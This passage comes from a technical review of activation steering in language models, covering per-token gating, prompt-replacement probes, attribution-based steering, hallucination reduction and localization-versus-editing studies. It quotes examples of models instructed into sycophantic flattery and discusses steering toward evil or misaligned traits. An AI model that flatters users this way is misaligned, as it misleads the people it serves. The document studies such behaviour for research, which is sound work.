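It is less clear how much the choice of tokens matters when half of them are steered. In a test of CLABS's components on Gemma, steering half the tokens with a constant probability reduced toxicity by 0.12. Using only the running average reduced it by 0.15, using only the current token by 0.21, and using both by 0.24. Most of the improvement came from the current token. Adding the running average contributed 0.03, little more than the standard deviation of 0.02. By this measure, a good gate doubles the effect of random steering. But in the earlier study, random steering alone reduced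 toxicity by 0.237 in the same model with about the same share of tokens. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the later test used continuations half as long and drew its texts differently, but they suggest very different estimates of how much a gate can improve on random steering.

Neither gate uses attribution, so they measure a feature's activity at a token but not its influence there. Activity is at least part of what matters for suppressing a feature, but for adding one, the gates rely on the assumption that tokens far from the target respond most. In the earlier four-token example, CFP would rate tokens 2, 3 and 4 equally, although adding the feature helped at one, did harm at another and had no effect at the third. The gates also add the same vector at every selected token, whereas *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that prompts act strongly on some tokens and barely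 on others.

### When a gate chooses badly

Gating, or steering only the tokens that meet some condition, can do more harm than steering every token. Herbster and colleagues tested two methods that intervene only when a token's projection ρ on the honesty or compassion direction falls below a boundary *m*. They get *m* from a classifier trained on good and bad answers. One method moves every such token to a fixed target well inside the good range. The other adds 2α(*m* − ρ) to the projection, so a token just below the boundary hardly moves. With α = 1 and *m* = 10, it adds 2 to a projection of 9 and 12 to a projection of 4.

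They then measured the side effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Llama scored 82.2% without steering.

| Method | MMLU with honesty steering | MMLU with compassion steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same vector at every token | about 69% | about 75% |
| Gate, fixed target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Gate, push in proportion to the shortfall | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The gate with a fixed target did worse than uniform steering on honesty because ordinary exam text often fell below the honesty boundary in Llama. The gate treated those neutral tokens as dishonest and moved them all the way to the target. The proportional method used the same boundary, but many of those tokens were presumably close to it, so they received only a small push.

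Steering every token raised Llama's honesty score to 75, compared with 77 for the fixed target and 62 for the proportional push, and it produced the highest compassion score of the three methods. Its drawbacks became clearer in longer conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word phrases within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18%, whereas with the proportional push the share stayed stable.

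These drawbacks matter for a model that people will use for long conversations, but much less for testing whether a latent can affect a behaviour at all, as OpenAI did with the top 100 latents. In such a test, a gate that skipped the important tokens could make a relevant latent look irrelevant. Steering every token at a suitable strength avoids that risk.

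## How strongly a prompt acts on each token

The gates in the previous experiments followed rules that researchers designed. Another way to decide how strongly to steer each token is to measure how strongly a prompt instruction that produces the same behaviour acts on it. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats the instruction as a kind of steering and measures how far it shifts the activations at each token of the reply.

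### Subtracting two runs of the same reply

The researchers first add an instruction to a question, for example to flatter the user, and let the model write a reply. They then run the model on that reply twice, once after the question with the instruction and once after the question alone. Both runs process the same reply, so every token in one has a counterpart in the other. Subtracting the activations at one layer gives the instruction's push at token *i*:

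Δᵢ = aᵢ (with instruction) − aᵢ (without instruction)

This is the combined effect of all layers up to that one. To measure a single layer's contribution, they give the layer its usual inputs from the run with the instruction, but replace the inputs at the instruction's tokens with activations from an unsteered run.

The instruction's push would amount to all-position steering under two assumptions:

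1. All the pushes lie along one direction *z*, so that Δᵢ = cᵢz.
2. The pushes have the same size at every token.

(Strictly, they must also have the same sign, since +2 and −2 are equal in size.)

Heyman and Vandeputte consider the first assumption plausible because earlier research found single directions that control behaviours. The second assumption fails, because when Llama 3.2 3B was instructed to be sycophantic, the push at layer 16 was strong at some tokens in its replies and close to zero at others. Other traits and models gave similar results.

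Attention could explain why the instruction affects some tokens more strongly than others. The reply is the same in both runs, so the instruction can affect the reply's activations only through attention, and attention weights vary from token to token. Suppose a head reads the same vector from the instruction at two tokens, with an attention weight of 0.6 at the first and 0.02 at the second. The vector it writes then has the same direction at both tokens but is 30 times as large at the first.

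### Where the push is strong

In one of the paper's examples, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial and asks whether the model agrees. The model replies that it "wholeheartedly" shares the user's sentiments, then praises their courage and self-awareness. In another, a user predicts that AI will replace most human jobs, and the model calls this "a truly visionary perspective".

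Heyman and Vandeputte report that the push is consistently stronger at sentence markers and at what they call branching points, where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. The start of the answer to "Would you agree?" is presumably a branching point, because the model could still disagree. The pattern makes sense, since a push at a full stop can influence how the next sentence begins. But their evidence is a visual reading of examples, and they give no fixed definition of a branching point.

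The tokens that the prompt acts on most strongly are fairly consistent across layers, unlike in the sentence about John and Mary, where the important position depended on the layer. Some layers, however, contribute almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. The measurement may also help in choosing which layer to steer. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier research had found best for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one after it.

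### A probe that sets the strength

If the strength of the push follows a pattern, a small model may be able to predict it from the activation at each token. Heyman and Vandeputte call their version a prompt steering replacement model. It steers without any instruction in the prompt:

a′ᵢ = aᵢ + α · λ(aᵢ) · z

λ(a) = max(0, w · a + b)

Here *z* is the steering direction and α is the overall strength. The probe λ sets the strength at each token from that token's activation *a*, using a learned vector *w* and a learned number *b*. If w · a + b is 1.5 at a full stop, the method adds 1.5αz. If it is −0.4 in the middle of a phrase, the method adds nothing. Unlike a gate with a budget, the probe can set any strength from zero upwards and steer any share of the tokens.

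The single-layer version applies this formula at one layer, so it can reproduce the instruction's effect only if later layers take nothing more from the instruction. The all-layer version has a separate probe and direction for every layer, and each probe reads activations that steering at earlier layers has already changed.

To build the training data for personality traits, the researchers combined each of 20 questions with five instructions and collected ten replies to each combination, for a total of 1,000 replies per trait and model. They discarded incoherent replies and those where the instruction had failed, so the replacement learns only from successes and could in principle outperform the instruction.

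They tried two training targets. The first is to match the activations from the run with the instruction, at the steered layer and every later one. The second is to make the instructed reply as likely as possible, without constraining the activations. A penalty discourages the probe from setting the strength to zero everywhere. They also trained constant steering vectors on both targets, which separates the benefit of varying the strength across tokens from the benefit of better training.

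### Results on three benchmarks

The first benchmark covers three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives the average trait score out of 100, with α adjusted so that steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. The "difference of averages" vector is the usual kind in steering research and was also used in the rhyme experiments. The other steering methods in the table were trained to match activations.

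| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, constant, difference of averages | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant, trained | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, per-token strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant, trained | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, per-token strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

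At a single layer, per-token strength helped in all three models, by 15 points on average. But better training of the constant vector had already added 21 points, and applying constant steering at every layer instead of one added another 38. When every layer was steered, per-token strength added less than one point on average, and constant steering did better in Llama 3.2 3B. Both all-layer methods matched or beat prompting in most cases, so per-token strength isn't necessary for strong control of these traits.

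The second benchmark, IFEval, tests instructions about format and language, such as avoiding commas or answering in German. A script checks whether the model complied. The steering methods below were trained to make the instructed reply likely, which usually worked better here. α was kept at 1. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed.

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
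| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, constant | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, per-token strength | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, constant | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, per-token strength | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Per-token strength matters much more here. At one layer, constant steering barely worked in three of the four models, while the probe brought compliance above 50% in all of them. Timing may matter more for a format rule than for a personality trait. Constant steering at all layers still did best in Mistral, though the text was less coherent, and prompting still did much better in Gemma 2 9B.

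Some of these failures follow from the design, because five of the instruction types include a detail such as the number of sections, and one learned direction can't represent both "two" and "three". Without those types, the all-layer version beat prompting in three of the four models. For several instruction types, however, training to match the activations barely reduced the error. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a push along one direction can't reproduce what those instructions do, so the first assumption sometimes fails too. When steering works in such cases, it produces the right output in a different way from the prompt.

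AxBench, the third benchmark, tests how well a model can bring a concept into its answers while staying fluent and relevant. It uses 500 concepts from SAE latents in each of two Gemma 2 models and scores the answers from 0 to 2.

| Layers and training target | Constant, 2B | Per-token, 2B | Constant, 9B | Per-token, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, match reply | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
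| One layer, match activations | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| All layers, match reply | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.827 |
| All layers, match activations | 0.783 | 0.871 | 1.053 | 1.120 |

Setting the strength per token gave better results in six of the eight comparisons, and the best version beat prompting, which scored 0.731 and 1.075 in the two models. The smaller model's gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, while the relevance of its answers fell from 1.76 to 1.43. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method imitates single instructions and can't yet replace a whole system prompt.

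### Later layers make constant steering uneven

The researchers also measured how closely each method reproduces the activations that the instruction produces. At each token, they divided the size of the error by the size of the change the instruction causes, so no steering gives an error of 1. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, constant steering at one layer had an error above 1 at that layer, so it reproduced the activations less closely than no steering did.

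Relative error makes constant steering look worse than it is. Suppose the instruction's pushes at four tokens are 6, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, all along one direction. Constant steering at their average, 2, has relative errors of 0.67, 3, 1 and 3, which average 1.92. Most of this comes from overshooting at the two tokens with the smallest push. The sum of squared errors, which isn't divided by the size of the push, is 21.5 for constant steering and 37.5 for no steering, so constant steering is better by that measure.

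In later layers, the relative error of single-layer constant steering fell below 1. By layer 26, ten layers after the intervention, its effect on the activations had begun to resemble the uneven pattern that the instruction produces. The later layers apparently weaken the effect at some tokens and strengthen it at others. This may be why constant steering works as well as it does, and it means that a constant intervention can produce an uneven effect.

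The all-layer replacement came closest to the instruction. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to those under the original instruction than were the activations under a differently worded instruction for the same trait. All-layer constant steering also had low errors, but the two methods learned very different directions. Different interventions can therefore produce similar activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte warn that a vector the all-layer method learns for a layer doesn't necessarily show what the instruction does at that layer.

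### Which of the changes affect the reply

The size of the push shows where the instruction changed the activations, but not which changes made the reply sycophantic. In the four-token example, the effect of a change was its size times the slope, and subtracting one run's activations from the other's gives only the size. A large push at a full stop could affect the next word less than a small push elsewhere, because the large push could lie mostly along directions that have little effect on later layers.

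In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) address the same gap for layers, pointing out that a change in a layer doesn't show that the layer is responsible for the behaviour. They compared the activations of 17 models with and without 20 system prompts. They then replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with those from a run without the prompt, and did the same for the five least changed. In 16 models, replacing the most changed layers altered the answers to ten coding questions more. This is weak evidence, because replacing activations that had hardly changed was bound to do little, and a replacement counted as altering the answers more if the difference was just one percentage point in the share of lines that looked like code.

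In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions in one word without using a particular word, usually the obvious answer. Rana then restored the activations from a run without this instruction, one layer at a time and only at the position where the model predicts its answer. Doing this at any of the first 18 of the 28 layers changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. Later layers could still get information about the instruction from other positions, so whatever the instruction had changed at this one was replaceable.

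When the model had obeyed, restoring the activation after the second-to-last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24. When it had disobeyed, restoring late activations lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely. The size of a push can't distinguish these two cases because it has no sign.

An instruction can also act through the words of the reply. Once the model has written that it shares the user's sentiments, those words make further flattery more likely. The subtraction cancels their influence because they are present in both runs. Zhu and Zhu, for example, steered OLMo 3 7B towards refusal at only the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions. The model began with "Sorry" and refused the whole request without further steering. Some of the later pushes that Heyman and Vandeputte measured may be equally unnecessary.

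To find out, one would have to cancel the push at selected tokens and measure the effect on what follows. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses a similar design for tokens in the prompt. It patches the instruction's key words, control tokens matched for position and length, and the last token before the reply, and counts how often each patch flips the answer. For the sycophantic replies, one could cancel the push at the full stops, then at an equal number of other tokens, and compare how much each change lowers the probability of the next flattering sentence. The pushes in the two sets would need to be similar in total size, or the test would have the same flaw as the comparison between layers.

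## Using attribution to choose which tokens to steer

Attribution could account for the slope, which the size of an instruction's push leaves out, because it multiplies the size of a change by the slope. A researcher could calculate a feature's attribution at every token and steer only where it is high. The closest methods either use attribution to choose something other than which tokens to steer, or choose the tokens without it.

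### Attribution that shapes the vector

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, object that most steering methods apply the same change at every token, whatever that token's influence on the output. Their method, GrAInS, starts from prompts that come with a good and a bad answer, and scores each word of the prompt by how much it favours the good one:

f(x) = log P(good answer | x) − log P(bad answer | x)

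Integrated gradients give each token a signed score, here by averaging the gradient between a blank input and the real one. As in Δ-attribution, the score compares two completions of the same prompt, but it is assigned to a token instead of an SAE latent.

The researchers then blank out the three tokens with the highest scores and record how the activation at the last token changes in each layer. They do the same for the three tokens with the most negative scores. Suppose the activation is (4, 1), and it becomes (1, 1) without the supporting tokens and (4, 3) without the opposing ones. The supporting tokens contribute (3, 0) and the opposing ones (0, −2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 2), which points towards the supporting tokens' contribution and away from the opposing tokens' contribution. GrAInS finds the main direction of each kind of contribution across 50 prompts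 before subtracting.

When the model answers a new question, GrAInS adds the resulting steering vector at every token position in every layer, with the same strength, and then restores each activation's original length. Attribution selects tokens in the 50 training prompts, and these tokens affect only the vector's direction.

Attribution requires an existing answer, so it can't select tokens to steer until the model has answered the question. One could let the model answer, calculate the attributions for that answer, and then have it answer again while steering the selected tokens, but this would at least double the compute.

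An ablation on Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the choice of tokens improves the vector. The average includes TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, and tests of toxicity and of faithfulness to a given passage.

| How GrAInS chose the tokens | TruthfulQA | Average of three tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 34.2% | 50.1% |
| At random | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| Gradient alone | 41.7% | 55.4% |
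| Gradient averaged over noisy inputs | 45.1% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.4% | 59.8% |

Steering random tokens produced about a third of the gain on TruthfulQA, so most of the gain depended on which tokens were chosen. (The plain gradient row isn't first-order attribution, because it leaves out the change in the input.) Accuracy peaked at three tokens in Llama and five in Qwen 2.5 7B, then fell as more were added. Nguyen and colleagues also checked the attribution scores by removing words from the prompt. Both models favoured the truthful answer more without the most negative tokens and less without the most positive ones.

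GrAInS barely affected general ability. Llama's score on the MMLU exam went from 69.27% to 69.15%, whereas a common method that adds a difference of averages lowered it to 51.49%. Nguyen and colleagues credit their method's localised nature, but restoring the activations' length could explain the result just as well. An earlier method that also restores the length, but doesn't select tokens by attribution, scored 69.18%.

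### Steering harder where the image matters

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, do vary the steering strength from token to token. (This is Ruipeng Zhang's team at South China University of Technology, a different group from the two Zhang teams mentioned earlier.) They work on vision-language models, which sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. The usual remedy is to take the difference between the activations with and without the image, average it over a whole reply, and add the resulting vector at every step.

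To see which tokens depend on the image, the researchers ran the model on the same reply with and without the image and compared each token's log-probability. If "dog" has a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.03 without it, the difference is ln 20, or about 3. For a token like "the", it might be zero. The difference was close to zero for most tokens, and a small fraction of tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total.

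Averaging over all tokens therefore weakens the signal. If a fraction *q* of the tokens carries a consistent shift and the rest carry only noise, the average is *q* times the shift. Dividing by *q* corrects the size, but the expected squared error is then about 1/*q* times as large as from averaging only the tokens that carry the shift. When *q* is 5%, it is 20 times as large. The same dilution affected the averaged attribution of a latent active at one token in 400.

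Zhang and colleagues next kept a reply fixed and measured how uniform steering changed the negative log-likelihood of each token, which rises when the token becomes less likely. Uniform steering changed the likelihood of many background words unrelated to the image, and of some words for objects that the model had described correctly. They compared this with an "oracle" schedule, which uses human annotations of the image to steer strongly at hallucinated words and other object words, and weakly elsewhere. Under the oracle, the changes were concentrated on the strongly steered words.

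The test's design partly guarantees that result, since weaker steering at background words changes them less. The test also used a reply the model had already written, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations the oracle would prevent. Such annotations also aren't available while a model is writing.

The practical method replaces them with a measure of how much the image affects the next word. At each step, the model predicts the next word with and without the image, and the method calculates the KL divergence between the two predictions, which is zero if they are identical. An S-shaped function converts this divergence into a strength between 0 and 1.5. With the published settings, the average divergence of 0.09 gives a strength of about 0.14, and a divergence of 1 gives about 1.05. A cap lowers the strength further where the model is already confident.

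The vector itself comes from the difference between the 5% of tokens most sensitive to the image and the 5% least sensitive. Training on human-corrected descriptions then refines it. On AMBER, a benchmark for image descriptions, the researchers tested the vector and the schedule separately:

| | LLaVA 1.5 7B, replies with a hallucination | LLaVA, real objects mentioned | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, replies with a hallucination | Qwen, real objects mentioned |
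| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 36.4% | 50.3% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Initial vector, constant strength | 35.9% | 45.4% | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| Refined vector, constant strength | 28.1% | 44.5% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| Refined vector, varying strength | 19.7% | 51.8% | 16.7% | 51.2% |

Steering at constant strength made the models hallucinate less but also mention fewer objects that were really there. Varying the strength reduced hallucinations further and restored most or all of the lost detail. A weaker constant vector would probably have restored some detail too, but it seems unlikely to have also prevented more hallucinations. Still, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their schedule with random steering at the same total strength, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the choice of tokens from the effect of the amount of steering.

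The second prediction increases the time per word from 31 to 64 milliseconds. The method also requires an input that can be removed. An image is a separate input, so it is simple to compare predictions with and without it. A disposition that a model acquired in fine-tuning, as in OpenAI's misaligned models, has no such input, although one could perhaps compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

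The gate uses no gradients. It measures how much the image matters at a step, not whether the steering vector will help there. The two seem correlated in practice, since hallucinated objects received more steering on average than correct objects, and both received more than other words.

### Choosing heads by their effect on a whole response

The gradient estimate does guide the intervention in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026), but it selects attention heads instead of tokens. The method addresses behaviours that no single word reveals, such as answering in verse. Two prompts differ in one respect, for example "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" before the same question, and the model writes a reply to each. The researchers then run the prose prompt with one head's output replaced by its value from the verse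 prompt, and calculate

score = log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

Suppose patching head A gives log-probabilities of −90 for the verse reply and −40 for the prose reply, and patching head B gives −70 and −42. Subtracting the prose value from the verse value gives scores of −50 for A and −28 for B, so B ranks higher. Each log-probability is a sum over the roughly 128 tokens of a reply, so a head can score well by making many tokens slightly more likely. A second version of the method estimates the same score from gradients.

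Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three tasks (inducing refusals, reducing sycophancy and switching to verse) on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They combined five ways of ranking heads with three ways of steering them, 12 fractions of heads and ten strengths, for a total of 16,200 settings across all tasks and models. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table gives success rates averaged over models, tasks, fractions and strengths.

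| How heads were ranked | Add a difference of averages | Overwrite with an average | Trained edit | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real patches | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear probe | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Setting each head to zero | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The gradient estimate did as well as real patches, which is good evidence that first-order attribution works on long, free-form replies. These averages probably understate the benefit of a good ranking, because one of the 12 fractions is 100%, where every ranking selects the same heads. The benefit was largest when steering with a simple difference of averages and smallest with the trained edit.

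For each head, this method applies a different steering vector at each token position in the prompt. It steers every position and doesn't rank them.

In some models and tasks, steering every head at strength 1 worked about as well as steering only the best few, although it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. Steering every head also did little harm to MMLU scores. The most harm tended to come from steering heads chosen by the rankings that found the smallest effective sets, probably because those heads were steered more strongly. With a difference of averages, the best settings for under 10% of heads used strengths of 6 to 10.

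### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

All these methods assume that finding where a model computes something shows where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original MLP outputs at one token in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the answer's probability this recovered. They changed facts with ROME, which edits the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

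Across 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, edits at a given layer did not work better for facts that tracing located at that layer, as they should if location guides editing. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

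ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so it may have left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same task as tracing itself.

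Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. On this view, tracing does show where the information is during a run, but that isn't necessarily the best place to change it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an intervention can succeed at a place the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first carries a fact but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is normally zero. The activation is (1, 0) for one fact and (−1, 0) for another. Replacing the first activation's projection onto the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the second's gives (0, −1). The output changes because the patch has made the second entry nonzero, even though that entry never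 carried the fact. Makelov and colleagues connect this effect with ROME-style edits and offer it as a reason why editing and localisation disagree.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the result depends on how one finds the location and what the edit is meant to achieve. (This is Phillip Guo's team, not the Guo and colleagues who compared scores for SAE latents.) They agree that causal tracing and attribution patching are poor guides, since fine-tuning only the components these methods select often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Fine-tuning only the MLPs that look up a fact worked better. They found these MLPs partly by checking at which layers an athlete's sport becomes readable from the activations.

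After the researchers changed the sports that models associated with selected athletes, they asked the models about those athletes in a new, multiple-choice format. Models edited at the lookup MLPs gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see if the other half came back. About 20% of that other half came back after edits at the lookup MLPs, compared with up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing.

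Guo and colleagues think that output-based methods favour the components that turn a stored fact into an answer. Editing those components leaves the fact in place, so a differently worded question can still retrieve it. Steering could have a similar problem, because an attribution for one completion shows where a feature affected that completion, and suppressing the feature at those tokens might not stop it from affecting the answer to a different question.

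### Success at a location can mislead

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extended the dispute to steering. An existing method for making models more truthful uses linear probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then adds a vector to each. Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca 7B and found that the selected heads worked far better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This result seemed to show that truthfulness was located in those heads.

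They then trained the interventions instead of calculating them from average activations. The selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but so did many of the random sets. They also trained interventions on one random head at a time. Five of the 24 heads they tried matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had a high probe score. So the selected heads' original advantage came from how the vectors were made, and successful steering at a location is poor evidence that the behaviour is localized there.

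This agrees with the results on verse and refusals, where the choice of heads mattered less for the trained edit. Training lets a vector adapt to a poor location, which a vector calculated in advance can't do. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's latents are more like vectors calculated in advance, because the SAE fixes each direction before steering begins. Location should therefore matter more for these latents than Wang and Veitch's trained interventions suggest, although this hasn't been shown for tokens.

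### From layers to tokens

The 2023 result from Hase and colleagues concerns layers. For each layer, they kept only the largest tracing effect over all tokens, and using the subject's last token instead gave similar results. Neither analysis addresses which token is best to edit. They do mention evidence that localisation can help with this choice. Tracing had pointed to the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets another. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence than this average.

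Tokens should also differ from layers because of the transformer's structure. A position's residual stream runs through every layer, so a later edit can overwrite what an earlier layer wrote. Only attention connects different positions, so if no later head reads from a token, no vector added there can change the rest of the reply, however well trained it is. In the rhyme experiments, patching the newline had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama, even though a classifier could predict the coming rhyme from it. But when later heads read from many tokens, those tokens can often replace each other, which may be why steering a random half of them kept most of the reduction in toxicity.

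Attribution is also closer to steering than causal tracing is to a weight edit, because both attribution and steering concern a change to activations during a run. If the intervention is ablation, attribution estimates the effect of exactly that change. It matches less closely when the intervention adds a fixed direction, as the four-token example showed.

Hase and colleagues' design would work for tokens too. One could steer one token at a time with the same vector, measure each effect, and check how well the attributions predict it. The comparison should include simple rules that need no attribution, such as always steering the last prompt token, which often worked for Zhu and Zhu. In the editing experiments, the tracing results added almost no predictive information once the layer was known. If a token's position in the prompt predicts the effect of steering as well as its attribution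 does, calculating attributions for each prompt would add little.
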